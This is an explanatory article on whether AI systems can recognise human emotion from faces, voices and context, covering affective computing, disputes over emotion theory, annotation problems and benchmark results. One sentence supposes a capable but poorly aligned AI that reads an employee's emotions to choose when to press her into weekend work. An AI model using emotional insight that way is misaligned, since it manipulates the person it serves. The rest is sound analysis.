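# Can AI Systems Model Human Emotion and Nonverbal Communication?

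## What does it mean for a machine to model emotion?

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that builds machines to recognise signs of human emotion, respond to them, or display such signs themselves. The electrical engineer Rosalind Picard named the field in *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the MIT Media Laboratory, and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Her 1997 book of the same title proposed that computers should recognise and express emotions and in some cases "have" them (the quotation marks are hers). Picard (2010), in a retrospective also called *Affective Computing*, recalls that a journal rejected the 1995 report and that one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine.

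In her 1995 report, Picard drew a distinction that much of the field still relies on. A person's emotional state is the condition they are in, their emotional experience is what they consciously perceive of it, and their emotional expression is what they reveal, willingly or not. Nobody else can observe the state directly, so Picard used "recognising emotions" to mean only measuring behaviour that, with high probability, accompanies an underlying emotion. A machine that models emotion in this sense represents how visible signs relate to hidden states. This definition leaves open whether the machine has emotional states of its own.

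### "I'm fine"

Suppose someone asks a colleague how she is, and she says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, looking away. People handle such moments in a second or two and seldom notice that they are doing several different tasks, each of which can fail independently. The designer of a machine has to separate these tasks.

The machine must first detect nonverbal cues, which are any signals other than the words. The main channels are the face, voice, gaze, gesture, posture and timing. For faces, researchers often use the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression down into action units, or visible muscle movements such as raising the inner brow. For voices, they measure prosody (pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing). Skin sensors add channels that a human observer lacks, including heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which rises slightly with sweat. At this level, the machine detects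 that the colleague spoke in a narrow pitch range and looked away. These are matters of fact, though the machine may measure them badly.

Expression recognition goes one step further and labels how she comes across, for example as sounding subdued or looking withdrawn. The label would be just as correct if she were an actress rehearsing the line.

Inferring the feeling is a separate task. The colleague may be hurt, tired, bored, or busy reading a message on another screen. When her words and voice suggest different feelings, context usually helps decide between them, such as the news that her manager turned down her proposal an hour ago. Picard sketched how a machine might do this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for guessing at what cannot be observed. The model assumes that a person is always in one of a few states, such as interest, distress or joy. It holds one set of probabilities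 for moving between states (from interest to joy is likelier than from distress to joy) and another for how each state affects the voice. For each candidate sequence of states, the program multiplies the probabilities of the moves by the probabilities of the observed sounds, then picks the sequence with the largest product. Engineers now mostly use neural networks, but the same logic applies. It also explains why knowing the individual helps so much. If this colleague's voice is always flat, its flatness is no evidence of distress. Picard argued that a recogniser needs only consistent patterns for one person in a known context, which are much easier to find than a code that holds for everybody. Psychologists have long disputed how far such a common code exists.

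Predicting what she will do is another separate task. She might leave early, snap at the next person who asks, or keep working as usual. A system could learn, without representing any feeling, that a flat "I'm fine" late in the day tends to come before leaving early, and a friend who knows exactly how hurt she is may still not know what she will do. Predictions are easier to check than inferences about her feelings, because by evening people can see what she did.

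Modeling emotion can also mean responding to it well, and a correct reading can still lead to a bad response. Telling someone "You seem upset" in front of the whole office may be accurate but unkind. Picard's example was a computer piano teacher that slows down and encourages a pupil who is frustrated and making many mistakes. The same response would be foolish if the pupil showed distress while playing every note correctly, because the piece might be a moving requiem or a key might be stuck.

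The last step is caring about her, which means giving weight to how things go for her, even when nobody is checking or when it requires a sacrifice. A salesman might carry out all the earlier steps skilfully in order to find the moment when she is least likely to refuse him. Researchers disagree on whether skill at reading people tends to come with caring about them.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, a philosophical paper on what people owe to machines, gives the example of an onlooker who concludes that a stranger crying in public is sad, but neither feels sad himself nor minds. Affective empathy is responding to another person's feeling with a fitting emotion of one's own. *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)*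 gives the counterexample of someone who is delighted when a friend has lost all their money. The same paper notes that the field has no agreed definition of empathy, but that the two parts are at least partly separable. Inferring the colleague's feeling is cognitive empathy, or a machine's nearest equivalent. Caring is not quite the same as affective empathy, since a person can share someone's distress and leave the room to escape it, and a good nurse can look after a patient without sharing the pain.

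### What kind of answer is a feeling?

The designers of a system that reports what the colleague feels must decide what form the report takes. The broadest word available is affect. *There is no happiness in positive affect*, a paper on how psychologists misread their own models, uses the word for every state that feels good or bad, including bodily comfort and discomfort, moods such as irritability, and emotions such as embarrassment.

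A machine can represent emotion as a name from a list or as a pair of numbers. Picard found that writers had proposed from two to twenty basic emotions, most commonly fear, anger, sadness and joy. The two numbers are valence, which is how pleasant the feeling is, and arousal (some papers call it activation), which is how activated the person is. They vary independently, which gives four combinations of high and low, and *Affect and Mindfulness as Predictors of Change in Mood Disturbance, Stress Symptoms*, a study of yoga for cancer survivors, attaches an everyday word to each.

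| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | energy | tension |
| Low arousal | calmness | tiredness |

The colleague's flat voice suggests low arousal, and her averted eyes perhaps unpleasant valence, so a system that represents emotion with those two numbers would place her near tiredness. It would have trouble separating anger from fear, which are both unpleasant and high in arousal. A system with a list of named emotions can separate them, but it has to assign one of those names to even a vague low mood. Neither scheme is settled science, and *Conscious experience and emotion* notes that some psychologists doubt whether arousal is a fundamental dimension.

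### The answer key

To train or test any of these systems, someone has to supply the right answers, which engineers call the ground truth. The term comes from mapping, where a surveyor can visit a site to check whether an aerial photograph really shows a river. No one can directly observe another person's feelings to make the same kind of check.

Researchers take the correct label for an emotion from one of three sources. For a clip of a colleague talking, observers can say what emotion they think they see, the colleague can report what she felt, or the researcher can rely on other evidence, either the situation (she has just had bad news) or her physiology. These can all differ. Three observers might say "neutral", she might say "annoyed", the situation might suggest disappointment, and a wristband might show that she was far more activated than she sounded.

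Models are most often checked against observers' labels because these are the easiest to collect, but observers disagree even with one another. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), two people who labelled the same 1,677 sentences chose the same main emotion for 42% of them and shared at least one label for 62%. Another annotator found emotion in only about a tenth of the sentences. Datasets commonly settle such differences by a vote or an average. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) argues that some of this disagreement is real information about how people hear emotion, which voting discards.

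A more serious problem arises when the answer key is wrong about what the person felt. In an invented example of 100 clips like the colleague's, the observers' verdict matches what the speaker says she felt in 50, and a system matches the observers' verdict in 90. Its developers can truthfully report 90% accuracy. But the system matches the speakers' own answers in at most 60 clips, which would require all 10 of its disagreements with the observers to be on clips they got wrong, and its answer to be right each time. If all 10 were on clips the observers got right, it would match the speakers in only 40. In general, if observers match the person at a rate *h* and the system matches the observers at a rate *s*, the system matches the person at a rate between *h* − (1 − *s*) and *h* + (1 − *s*), within the limits of zero and one. With *s* at 90%, that rate is within 10 percentage points of *h*,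 which the developers may never have measured.

The errors may also be systematic. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' own labels with those of outside annotators in customer-service conversations and found a recurring mismatch, in which customers reported annoyance and annotators labeled them neutral. This closely matches the colleague's case, and a system trained on such annotators' labels will learn to classify her by her literal words.

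In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained a voice model on podcast clips labelled by observers, then tested it on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight after talking. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the model's arousal ratings scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Its valence score fell less, from 0.42 to 0.26. These drops are hardly a fault in the model, because the observers' own ratings of these recordings scored only −0.04 against the speakers' on arousal and 0.30 on valence. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since observers rated segments of about twelve seconds while speakers gave one rating for about two minutes of talk, but averaging the segments did not bring the arousal ratings into agreement.

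In a second dataset, of acted conversations, observers and speakers agreed much more closely, at 0.56 on arousal and 0.78 on valence. The speakers had rated themselves after watching the recordings, and El-Tawil and colleagues think this likely explains the difference. That seems right, since people watching recordings of themselves see what an observer sees. The same researchers found that valence became much easier to predict (0.6 to 0.8) when people talked about things of personal significance, which is encouraging for uses such as therapy. But a language model rated the significance, and the same model also produced the highest of those scores. The researchers checked only a tenth of its significance ratings, looking for obvious errors.

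Written text shows a similar gap. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 social media users label 729 of their own posts from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral", then asked strangers and five AI models to label the same posts. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of the writer's labels that the reader found with the share of the reader's labels that were right. A perfect score is 1. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, other strangers 0.28, and the models 0.40. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their score is weak evidence about current models, but the human scores don't have this limitation. The users marked the emotions they believed each post *expressed*, which may differ from what they felt while writing it.

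Picard did not consider self-report the true measure of emotion, or other measures mere substitutes for it. Reading the psychology literature in the 1990s, she found that almost everyone relied on questionnaires even though they knew the answers were unreliable and sometimes wrong. Many people have no accurate sense of what they are feeling, and some who do would rather not say.

Physiological signals avoid that difficulty but have their own. Picard describes Jodie, a young autistic woman who wore a skin-conductance wristband on an evening when organisers had delayed her talk. Jodie started pacing, which she thought helped, but stopped when a friend told her it didn't. The recording showed that her skin conductance fell while she paced and rose after she switched to repetitive movements. When the friend saw this, she promised not to interfere again. The sensor data matched Jodie's own account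 and contradicted her friend's. But skin conductance tracks only arousal. Jodie's also peaked during her presentation, and the recording could not show whether she felt dread or exhilaration.

A person's situation alone is weak evidence of their emotion, as Picard illustrated with a lottery example. A computer receives the winning number, has a record that its owner played it, and predicts that the owner will be elated. But the owner arrives distraught, having lost the ticket.

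Whether to score a system against observers' judgments or against what the person actually feels depends on what the system is for. A film studio that wants to know whether a line reading comes across as sad needs observers' judgments, and the actor's own mood doesn't matter. A crisis line needs to know how the caller feels.

### Models, rewards and aims

Most of the systems now in question are language models or grew out of them. A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a word. To predict well, it has to learn a great deal about what people say and when, including that people who say "I'm fine" after bad news often are not. But a model that receives only a transcript has no information about the speaker's tone of voice or averted eyes unless someone describes them in the text.

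A multimodal model takes in images, sound or video as well as text. Given a recording, it has access in principle to cues such as a flat tone or a turn of the head, but it may still answer mainly from the words.

Training by reward usually comes after this first stage. The model produces answers, people or another program score them, and the developers adjust the network to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for what the developers want. If the colleague gives a soothing reply a thumbs-up, the developers learn that she liked it at the time, but they rarely collect data on whether it helped her.

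A system's capability is what it can do, and its alignment is whether it pursues what people want. Detecting cues, labelling expressions, inferring feelings and predicting behaviour are all capabilities. Responding well depends on both capability and alignment, because it takes skill and a suitable aim. Caring about a person's welfare is a matter of alignment, at least in its outward form, since a system might reliably act for someone's good without feeling anything. A capable system could still be poorly aligned if, for example, it read an employee's emotions perfectly and used them to choose the best moment to ask her to work the weekend.

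## How much do faces, voices and bodies reveal about feelings?

People and machines can infer emotions only from the information available to them. *Context Reconsidered* (2022), by the Northeastern University psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, describes a news photograph of a woman with furrowed eyebrows, tightly shut eyes and a gaping mouth. She looks terrified when the photograph is closely cropped, but the full version shows the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A sharper camera would do little to help a viewer of the cropped version tell terror from triumph, because the evidence that distinguishes them is outside the frame.

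Psychologists have argued for a century about how much a face alone reveals about feelings, though all sides accept that context can change what a face appears to mean.

### Two theories

Basic emotion theory holds that a few emotions are innate and have typical expressions that all cultures share. It goes back to Charles Darwin's *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872). The French physician Guillaume-Benjamin-Amand Duchenne had photographed people while he contracted their facial muscles with electric current, and his pictures inspired Darwin to propose that certain movements are universal signs of emotion. Darwin did not think these movements had any use, and Barrett points out in *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an opinion article in Scientific American, that he called them "purposeless" more than ten times. She traces the idea that these movements serve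 a social function to a 1924 book by the psychologist Floyd Allport.

The theory's best-known modern advocate is Paul Ekman, who published the Facial Action Coding System with Wallace Friesen in 1978. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) lists one of their experiments among the field's landmarks. In that experiment, people heard a story about one of six emotions and picked the face that matched it.

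In the serious version of the theory, anger is an evolved response to a recurring problem, and it coordinates changes in the body, motivation and behaviour. Its facial expression varies around a prototype of furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips, so an angry person may add a movement or leave one out. Larger departures happen when people suppress their expressions, follow local rules about who may show what, or have picked up something like a regional dialect of expression. An angry person who smiles therefore does not refute this version. It would refute only a cruder one, which hardly anyone believes, in which every angry person scowls and every scowl means anger. But the prototype must still appear often enough in anger, and rarely enough elsewhere, for an observer to infer anger from it.

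The psychologist Dacher Keltner and the data scientist Alan Cowen have also moved the theory away from Ekman's short list. They argue that faces, voices and postures express many more than six states, including embarrassment, triumph and sympathy, and that these often blend. If they are right, poor experimental results for the six prototypes show that the list was too short, not that faces are uninformative.

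Constructed emotion is the view that the brain builds each emotion from bodily feeling, learned concepts and context. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) describes how the brain uses past experience to predict what kind of event its sensations from the outside world and affective sensations from the body amount to. On this account, a racing heart on a high ledge becomes fear because the person has learned a concept of fear and the ledge fits it. The same racing heart at the start of a sprint might become excitement. The concept of fear covers very mixed cases, since fear of heights has different features from fear of spiders or of meeting strangers. People's concepts also differ with their experience and culture.

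Barrett compares an emotion to a biological species. Before *On the Origin of Species*, scholars believed that each species had an ideal form and regarded individual differences as errors. Darwin instead described a species as a population of varied individuals. Barrett thinks that anger is also a population of varied cases with no ideal form, and that an angry person makes whatever face suits the situation. Scowling may help remove one obstacle, and laughing another. She concludes that nobody should expect an emotion to have a fixed facial expression, not that emotions are unreal.

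Both theories allow for variation, so one angry man who smiles isn't evidence for either. They disagree about how much variation there is, and that amount also limits how well a stranger or a camera can judge what someone feels.

### Agreement about posed faces

Most of the evidence for universal expressions comes from experiments in which people look at photographs of posed faces and choose an emotion from a short list. Barrett cites a 2002 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which participants from Western countries chose the expected emotion about 85% of the time. In cultures less similar to the United States, such as Japan, Malaysia and Ethiopia, the figure was 72%. Guessing from a list of six emotions would be right about 17% of the time.

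Barrett objects that the list itself produces some of the agreement. About 95% of the studies in that meta-analysis used one, and a participant who must choose between "anger", "fear" and four other emotions cannot answer "confusion" or "gastric discomfort". Answers vary more when researchers take the list away. People looking at a scowl may decide the person is sad, concentrating, hungry, or hoping to avoid a conversation. If the options include descriptions that aren't emotions, people often choose those, sometimes more often than the emotions. Barrett counts 11 articles since 2008 that used less restrictive methods in small-scale societies, and all of them documented considerable variation in what people saw in the supposedly universal faces.

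A list alone seems unlikely to lift agreement from 17% to 72%, so posed faces probably carry some information that people in many places recognize. But these experiments measure only expression recognition. The people in the photographs may not have felt anything, so even perfect agreement would not show how often angry people make the face that viewers identify as angry.

### What angry people do with their faces

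In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether faces reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They looked for reliability, meaning that people in a given emotional state regularly make the expected face, and specificity, meaning that they seldom make it in other states. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but judged both reliability and specificity to be limited. They also concluded that researchers had not studied culture and context well enough to say how far the findings generalise.

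Barrett writes in an opinion article that people in urban cultures scowl in only about 35% of cases of anger, even counting partial scowls. Her figure comes from meta-analyses of studies that measured facial movement during emotion. A device that treated scowling as the sign of anger would miss about two-thirds of those cases. It would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they concentrate or have gas.

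A basic emotion theorist can reply that many people in the other 65% were hiding their anger or were too mildly annoyed to show it. That may well be true, and it matters to the theory. But it makes little difference to someone trying to read a face, who sees no scowl whether the person suppressed it or never started to make one.

Anger in a laboratory may also not represent anger in everyday life. For a 2021 study, Le Mau, Barrett and colleagues used photographs of professional actors, who portray emotion convincingly for a living. The photographer Howard Schatz had given the actors detailed scenarios to act out, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley, and had published the pictures in two books. His scenarios contained no emotion words, so they didn't prompt the actors to make a stock "angry face". Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion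 from someone’s facial movements* describes what the researchers did with 604 of the 731 photographs. They left out those in which hands or a tilted head obscured the face.

First, 839 volunteers read the scenarios without the pictures and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The median ratings determined which emotion each scenario represented. Three experts then coded the muscle movements in every photograph. A machine-learning analysis showed that actors portraying the same emotion used a variety of facial movements, and that similar movements appeared in portrayals of different emotions. If anger had a characteristic face, the photographs for the anger scenarios would have shared a set of movements that the others lacked.

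The researchers also asked 842 other volunteers to rate the faces alone, and 845 to rate each face together with its scenario. Ratings of the faces alone did not reliably match ratings of the same faces with their scenarios. Volunteers given both the face and the scenario drew the emotional meaning mainly from the scenario.

This is good evidence against stock expressions, at least among skilled actors, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about feelings. The emotion labels came from readers' judgments of what each scenario evoked, and nobody recorded what the actors felt. A biker looking at his damaged motorcycle might be angry, astonished and close to tears within a few seconds, so some of the variety among expressions labeled "anger" may come from scenarios that evoke other emotions too. The pictures were also stills, which don't show the timing of an expression.

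Voices and bodies are not easy to read either. Barrett says the same variation occurs in every measure researchers have tried, including the voice, physiology and brain activity. Posture can help people interpret a face, but it does so by changing what the face seems to mean. A wrinkled nose and scrunched-up eyes look like disgust on their own but can look like anger above balled fists.

### Six million videos

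The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Cowen and Keltner. In Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, Cowen recalls that he came to the field as a sceptical data scientist and saw researchers interpret the same data in radically different ways. He blamed the data, which were often too few and too constrained to support any of the complex theories proposed, so he collected far more.

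Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used machine learning to classify facial expressions in 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries, filmed at events such as weddings (described in Lindquist, 2022). They reported in 2021 that each of 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in its own set of contexts, and that about 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. The 70% describes how similar the regions were to one another, not how often the program was right about people.

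They later studied vocal bursts, wordless sounds such as sighs, chuckles and shrieks. About 4,000 people in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela imitated recorded bursts and judged what each one expressed. A neural network distinguished 24 kinds of burst, and the meanings people gave them were 79% the same across the five countries.

Barrett objects to how the researchers collected the labels for the videos. The system was trained on faces labelled by people who could choose only from emotion words, so they could call a face "angry" but not "scowling". The labels therefore already depended on the link between movement and emotion that the study appeared to support. No one could check what the people in the videos were feeling, either.

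The objection is a good one, but part of the finding would hold even if it were correct. Even if the system's "anger" is only a scowl under another name, scowls, or whatever the system was detecting, still occur in similar situations in Brazil and in Korea. Whether the occasion was a wedding doesn't depend on what the labellers thought of the faces. The objection is more serious for vocal bursts, because that finding is about the meanings people attribute to a sound, and someone who imitates a recorded shriek need not be frightened.

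Neither study can show how much one face reveals about one person. With 6 million videos, researchers can confidently detect even a very small tendency. People everywhere might smile somewhat more at weddings than at bus stops, but a smile could still be a poor guide to whether a particular guest was enjoying herself.

### Can machine learning settle the dispute?

Many scientists hoped that it would, but Barrett thinks it has not, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). The article mentions a program that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These figures add up to 100%. A program of this kind can only divide its rating among the categories its designers supplied, so its output is no evidence that they chose the right ones.

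The same worry applies to more careful work. In supervised learning, researchers give a program labeled examples and train it to reproduce the labels. In unsupervised learning, they withhold the labels and see what groups the program forms. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, compared the two methods to ask whether machine learning is suited to discovering true psychological categories. A supervised program that sorts recordings into "fear" and "anger" better than chance has found some difference between the two groups, but it could probably also find differences if the recordings were divided in many other ways.

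In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed brain data from an earlier study. That study had assumed that emotions are distinct types and reported that patterns of brain activity corresponded to ratings of 34 emotion categories. Westlin and colleagues instead assumed that each emotion is a population of varied cases. They no longer found the correspondences, but did find significant variation between individuals.

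Barrett co-wrote the paper, and her theory predicted its result. A critic could say that the researchers' assumptions shaped what they found, just as a critic could say of the actor study. The paper recommends that researchers not take a hypothesis seriously until several methods of analysis support it, which applies to its own result too. Both camps could follow this advice by each analysing the same recordings with both methods and keeping only the findings that every analysis supports.

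Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, doubt that evidence alone can settle the argument. They describe a meta-analysis of about 100 studies in which 22,000 people from 20 countries labelled posed scowls as anger more often than chance. One side concludes that humans express anger by scowling, while the other sees people agreeing under the particular conditions of one kind of experiment. Barrett and Theriault think the two sides misunderstand each other because they use the same words for different things.

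### Innate behaviours and learned concepts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that Ekman's and Barrett's theories are both partly right because they describe different things that share the name "emotion". Humans have innate behaviours, such as vomiting, laughing and a certain kind of smile, which old circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus produce without learning. Humans also learn emotion concepts, which vary between cultures. Byrnes thinks that most of what Ekman wrote becomes correct if you replace "emotion" with "innate behaviour", and that Barrett's account describes how people come to understand their own states as "happiness" or "guilt".

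He offers an analogy with rocks. A geology textbook is about rocks, while a study of how different cultures classify rocks is about concepts of rocks, so both can be accurate.

Readers of Byrnes's argument were quick to object that Ekman, like most people, used "emotion" to mean something people feel, so a theory of innate behaviours is not quite Ekman's. Byrnes accepts this and says that he is offering a revised version. In *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger also argue that the theories are closer than they look, and try to reconcile them from an evolutionary perspective.

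The distinction explains how a signal can be innate and still be ambiguous. Laughter may well be innate in all humans, but people also laugh when they are nervous, so a listener who recognizes a laugh still has to work out whether the person is amused.

### What a scowl is worth

A reader of faces can make do without a winner in this dispute. What it needs is the strength of the evidence that a cue provides, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how to use it. Write *A* for "this person is angry" and *S* for "this person is scowling". Then

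P(*A* given *S*) = P(*S* given *A*) × P(*A*) ÷ [P(*S* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*S* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)].

The formula uses three numbers. The first is the share of angry people who scowl, which Barrett puts at 35%. The second is the share of non-angry people who scowl, assumed here to be 5%. The third is the base rate, or how common anger is in the population, also assumed to be 5%.

In a group of 2,000 such people, 100 would be angry, and 35 of those would scowl. Of the 1,900 who were not angry, 95 would scowl. A camera would pick out 130 scowling faces, but only 35 of them, or 27%, would belong to angry people. A scowl therefore raises the chance of anger from 5% to 27%, but someone who assumed that every scowling person was angry would be wrong nearly three times in four.

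Now suppose that all 2,000 people are in the position of Schatz's biker, each looking at a motorcycle that a stranger has just hit, and that half of them are angry. Of the 1,000 angry people, 350 scowl, and of the other 1,000, 50 do. So 350 of the 400 scowlers are angry, or about 88%. The link between scowling and anger is the same as before, but a scowl is now fairly strong evidence of anger rather than a weak hint.

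| Chance of anger before looking | After a scowl | After no scowl |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 3% |
| 20% | 64% | 15% |
| 50% | 88% | 41% |

A calm face is weak evidence that someone isn't angry. Because most angry people don't scowl, a biker who isn't scowling still has a 41% chance of being angry (right-hand column).

Odds make the roles of face and context easier to compare. A scowl is seven times as common among angry people as among others (35% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of anger by seven, from 1:19 to 7:19 in the crowd and from 1:1 to 7:1 among the bikers. Learning about the motorcycle multiplies the odds by 19, from 1:19 to 1:1. In this example context changes the odds more than the face does, which fits what the volunteers did with the actors' photographs. But these factors depend on the assumed numbers. If 15% of people who are not angry scowl, the scowl multiplies the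 odds by only 2.3, and the chances of anger after a scowl fall to 11% in the crowd and 70% among the bikers.

Several weak cues can add up. If a raised voice is four times as common in angry people as in others, then a scowl and a raised voice together increase the probability that someone in the crowd is angry from 5% to about 60%. This assumes that the two cues are independent apart from their link to anger. If people who scowl for other reasons also tend to raise their voices, as they might when straining to hear in a noisy bar, the true probability is lower.

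Context can also change how strongly the scowl itself indicates anger. In an examination hall, perhaps 30% of students who are not angry scowl with concentration. A scowl there would raise the chance of anger from 5% to only about 6%.

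## How accurately do current systems read expressions?

The scowl calculations assumed a camera that recognises every scowl, but real systems make mistakes at that step too. The number of mistakes depends on how a system turns a recording into a label. A published score also depends on who decided which label was correct.

### From a clip to a label

Until recently, most systems used a chain of separate programs to process a recording such as a four-second clip of the colleague saying "I'm fine". One program found her face in each frame and cropped the image around it. Another located points such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows, and used their positions to estimate the strength of each action unit. A third cut the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measured the pitch and energy (roughly, loudness) of each slice, and summarised the results, for example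 as a low average pitch with little variation.

The system then has to combine the channels into one judgment, a step called fusion. It can join all the measurements into one list and pass that to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples. Or it can classify each channel separately and average the results. Suppose the face classifier gives 50% neutral, 30% sad and 20% angry, and the voice classifier gives 20%, 60% and 20%. The averages are 35%, 45% and 20%, so the system outputs "sad".

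Engineers later replaced many of the hand-chosen measurements with features that neural networks learn, but they kept the same sequence of steps. According to the review *Emotion Recognition and Generation* (2025), researchers focused mostly on faces, partly because computer vision had already produced many trained models and datasets.

A mistake early in the chain can carry through to every later step. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the team's earlier model, Emotion-LLaMA, which relied on a separate program, OpenFace, to extract the face. The earlier model also averaged each channel into a single summary, which discarded the timing. Both faults would matter in the colleague's clip. A face detector is more likely to lose her face when she looks away, and that may be the most informative moment in the recording.

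A multimodal language model replaces most of this chain. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *XEmoGPT*, describe a typical design. A visual encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, turns each frame into a list of numbers. An audio encoder does the same for short stretches of sound. Further layers convert these lists into tokens, the units in which a language model also receives fragments of words. The language model then gets the visual tokens *Z*ᵥ, the audio tokens *Z*ₐ, the transcript *T* and an instruction *P*, and produces a response *R*:

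*R* = LLM(*Z*ᵥ, *Z*ₐ, *T*, *P*).

The model writes its response one fragment at a time, basing each on all the input and what it has already written. For the colleague, it might answer that she sounds subdued, avoids eye contact and is probably disappointed. Developers can change the task by rewriting the instruction. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes this as the main attraction for researchers, who could measure qualities such as arousal using a written definition and very few labelled examples.

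The encoders are a weak point in this design. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that general-purpose encoders capture the overall content of a scene but are not very sensitive to fine emotional cues. An encoder trained on captioned pictures will preserve "a woman at a desk" but may drop a raised inner brow, which captions seldom mention. The language model cannot recover a detail the encoder has dropped. XEmoGPT therefore adds modules trained to match video and sound with descriptions of emotional cues. Emotion-LLaMAv2 uses no face detector and replaces a single average with many tokens spread across the picture and over time.

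### From fixed lists to free description

A classifier with six or seven categories has to call a disappointed person sad, angry or neutral, while a language model can answer "disappointed and a bit embarrassed". Researchers call this open-vocabulary recognition. In *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on it, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the best arrangement, one model wrote down emotional clues from the video and another wrote down clues from the sound, then a language model inferred the emotions from both sets of notes and the subtitles. Video was the most useful channel. Closed commercial language models had surprisingly little advantage over openly available ones.

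Free answers are harder to score. Suppose the annotators wrote "annoyed, tired" and the system wrote "irritated, sad, tired". Exact matching would credit only "tired", so researchers count "irritated" as "annoyed" by using emotion wheels, which are charts that group related terms. The system has then found both of the annotators' emotions, and two of its three answers are right, which gives an F1 score of 0.8.

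Free descriptions also take annotators longer to write, so developers increasingly use models to write them. A survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*, lists who labelled 12 evaluation datasets. Models led the labelling for four of them, with people assisting. A high score on one of those four partly measures agreement with another model, which may make the same mistakes.

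### Scores on faces and video

Posed photographs are the easiest for AI systems to read. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarises a test on NimStim, a set of photographs in which people pose named emotions. GPT-4o chose the intended emotion for 86% of the faces, Gemini 2.0 Experimental for 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 74%. According to the summary, the first two were comparable to human raters. The models had most trouble with fear, which they labelled as surprise in 36% to 52% of cases. Developers have since replaced all three models.

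The scores depend heavily on the photographs. The industry site AIMultiple tested 12 vision-capable models on 70 labelled pictures of faces and got scores between 51% and 67%, with only 22% for anger. With so few pictures, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which helps explain why the site found no statistically significant difference between any two models.

Video is closer to what a system would encounter in use. MME-Emotion, a 2025 benchmark, has more than 6,000 clips and eight emotional tasks. The best recognition score among the 20 multimodal models first tested on it was 39.3%, but *MER-R1* has since reported a new best result. The MER-R1 developers noticed that models that answer at once tend to name more of the right emotions, while models that reason first name fewer wrong ones, so they trained a single model to do both. EmoBench-M, also from 2025,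 ranges from recognition of explicit signals to conversations and socially complex scenes. Its designers found a clear gap between the models of that time and people.

Peng and colleagues tried to make such results easier to compare by merging twelve existing datasets, about 130,000 clips, into one called MMEVerse. They report that Emotion-LLaMAv2 beats the openly available models Qwen2.5-Omni and AffectGPT on it. Judging by the datasets' sizes and sources, about 65% of the clips come from films, television series or actors in a laboratory. MMEVerse therefore mostly tests whether a system can recognise emotion that a performer wanted an audience to recognise, whereas people at work often want to hide what they feel.

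In *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (July 2026), Zheng, Fu and colleagues asked whether good scores require a large model. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and most emotion models of this kind have at least 7 billion. The researchers used a "teacher" built around a language model with 8 billion parameters to train a "student" called Light-MER, which has 855 million in total. They trained the student to match the teacher's internal activity just before the teacher produced each token, rather than to copy the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. They expected copying the probabilities to help little, because the teacher put 98% of its probability on a single token and so gave almost no information about the alternatives.

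Across nine test sets, the large teacher model averaged 73.93 out of 100, while a small student model trained only on the correct answers averaged 70.61. Training the student to copy the teacher's probabilities raised its average to 73.49, and training it to match the teacher's internal activity instead raised it to 74.16. A final round of training by reward brought the student to 74.61. The finished student scored higher than the teacher on seven of the nine sets, needs 2.54 gigabytes of memory and can label a clip in about half a second, which would suit a phone or a small robot. This is a good result, but producing the small model required a large one, and the comparison covers other research models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, not the largest commercial systems.

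On the four sets with basic emotion labels, a system can improve its hit rate simply by naming more emotions, because an answer counts as a hit if the correct label appears anywhere among the emotions named. The final round of training rewarded short answers, and the hit rate then fell on all four sets, by up to four points. Zheng and colleagues explain that a shorter description is less likely to include the benchmark's word.

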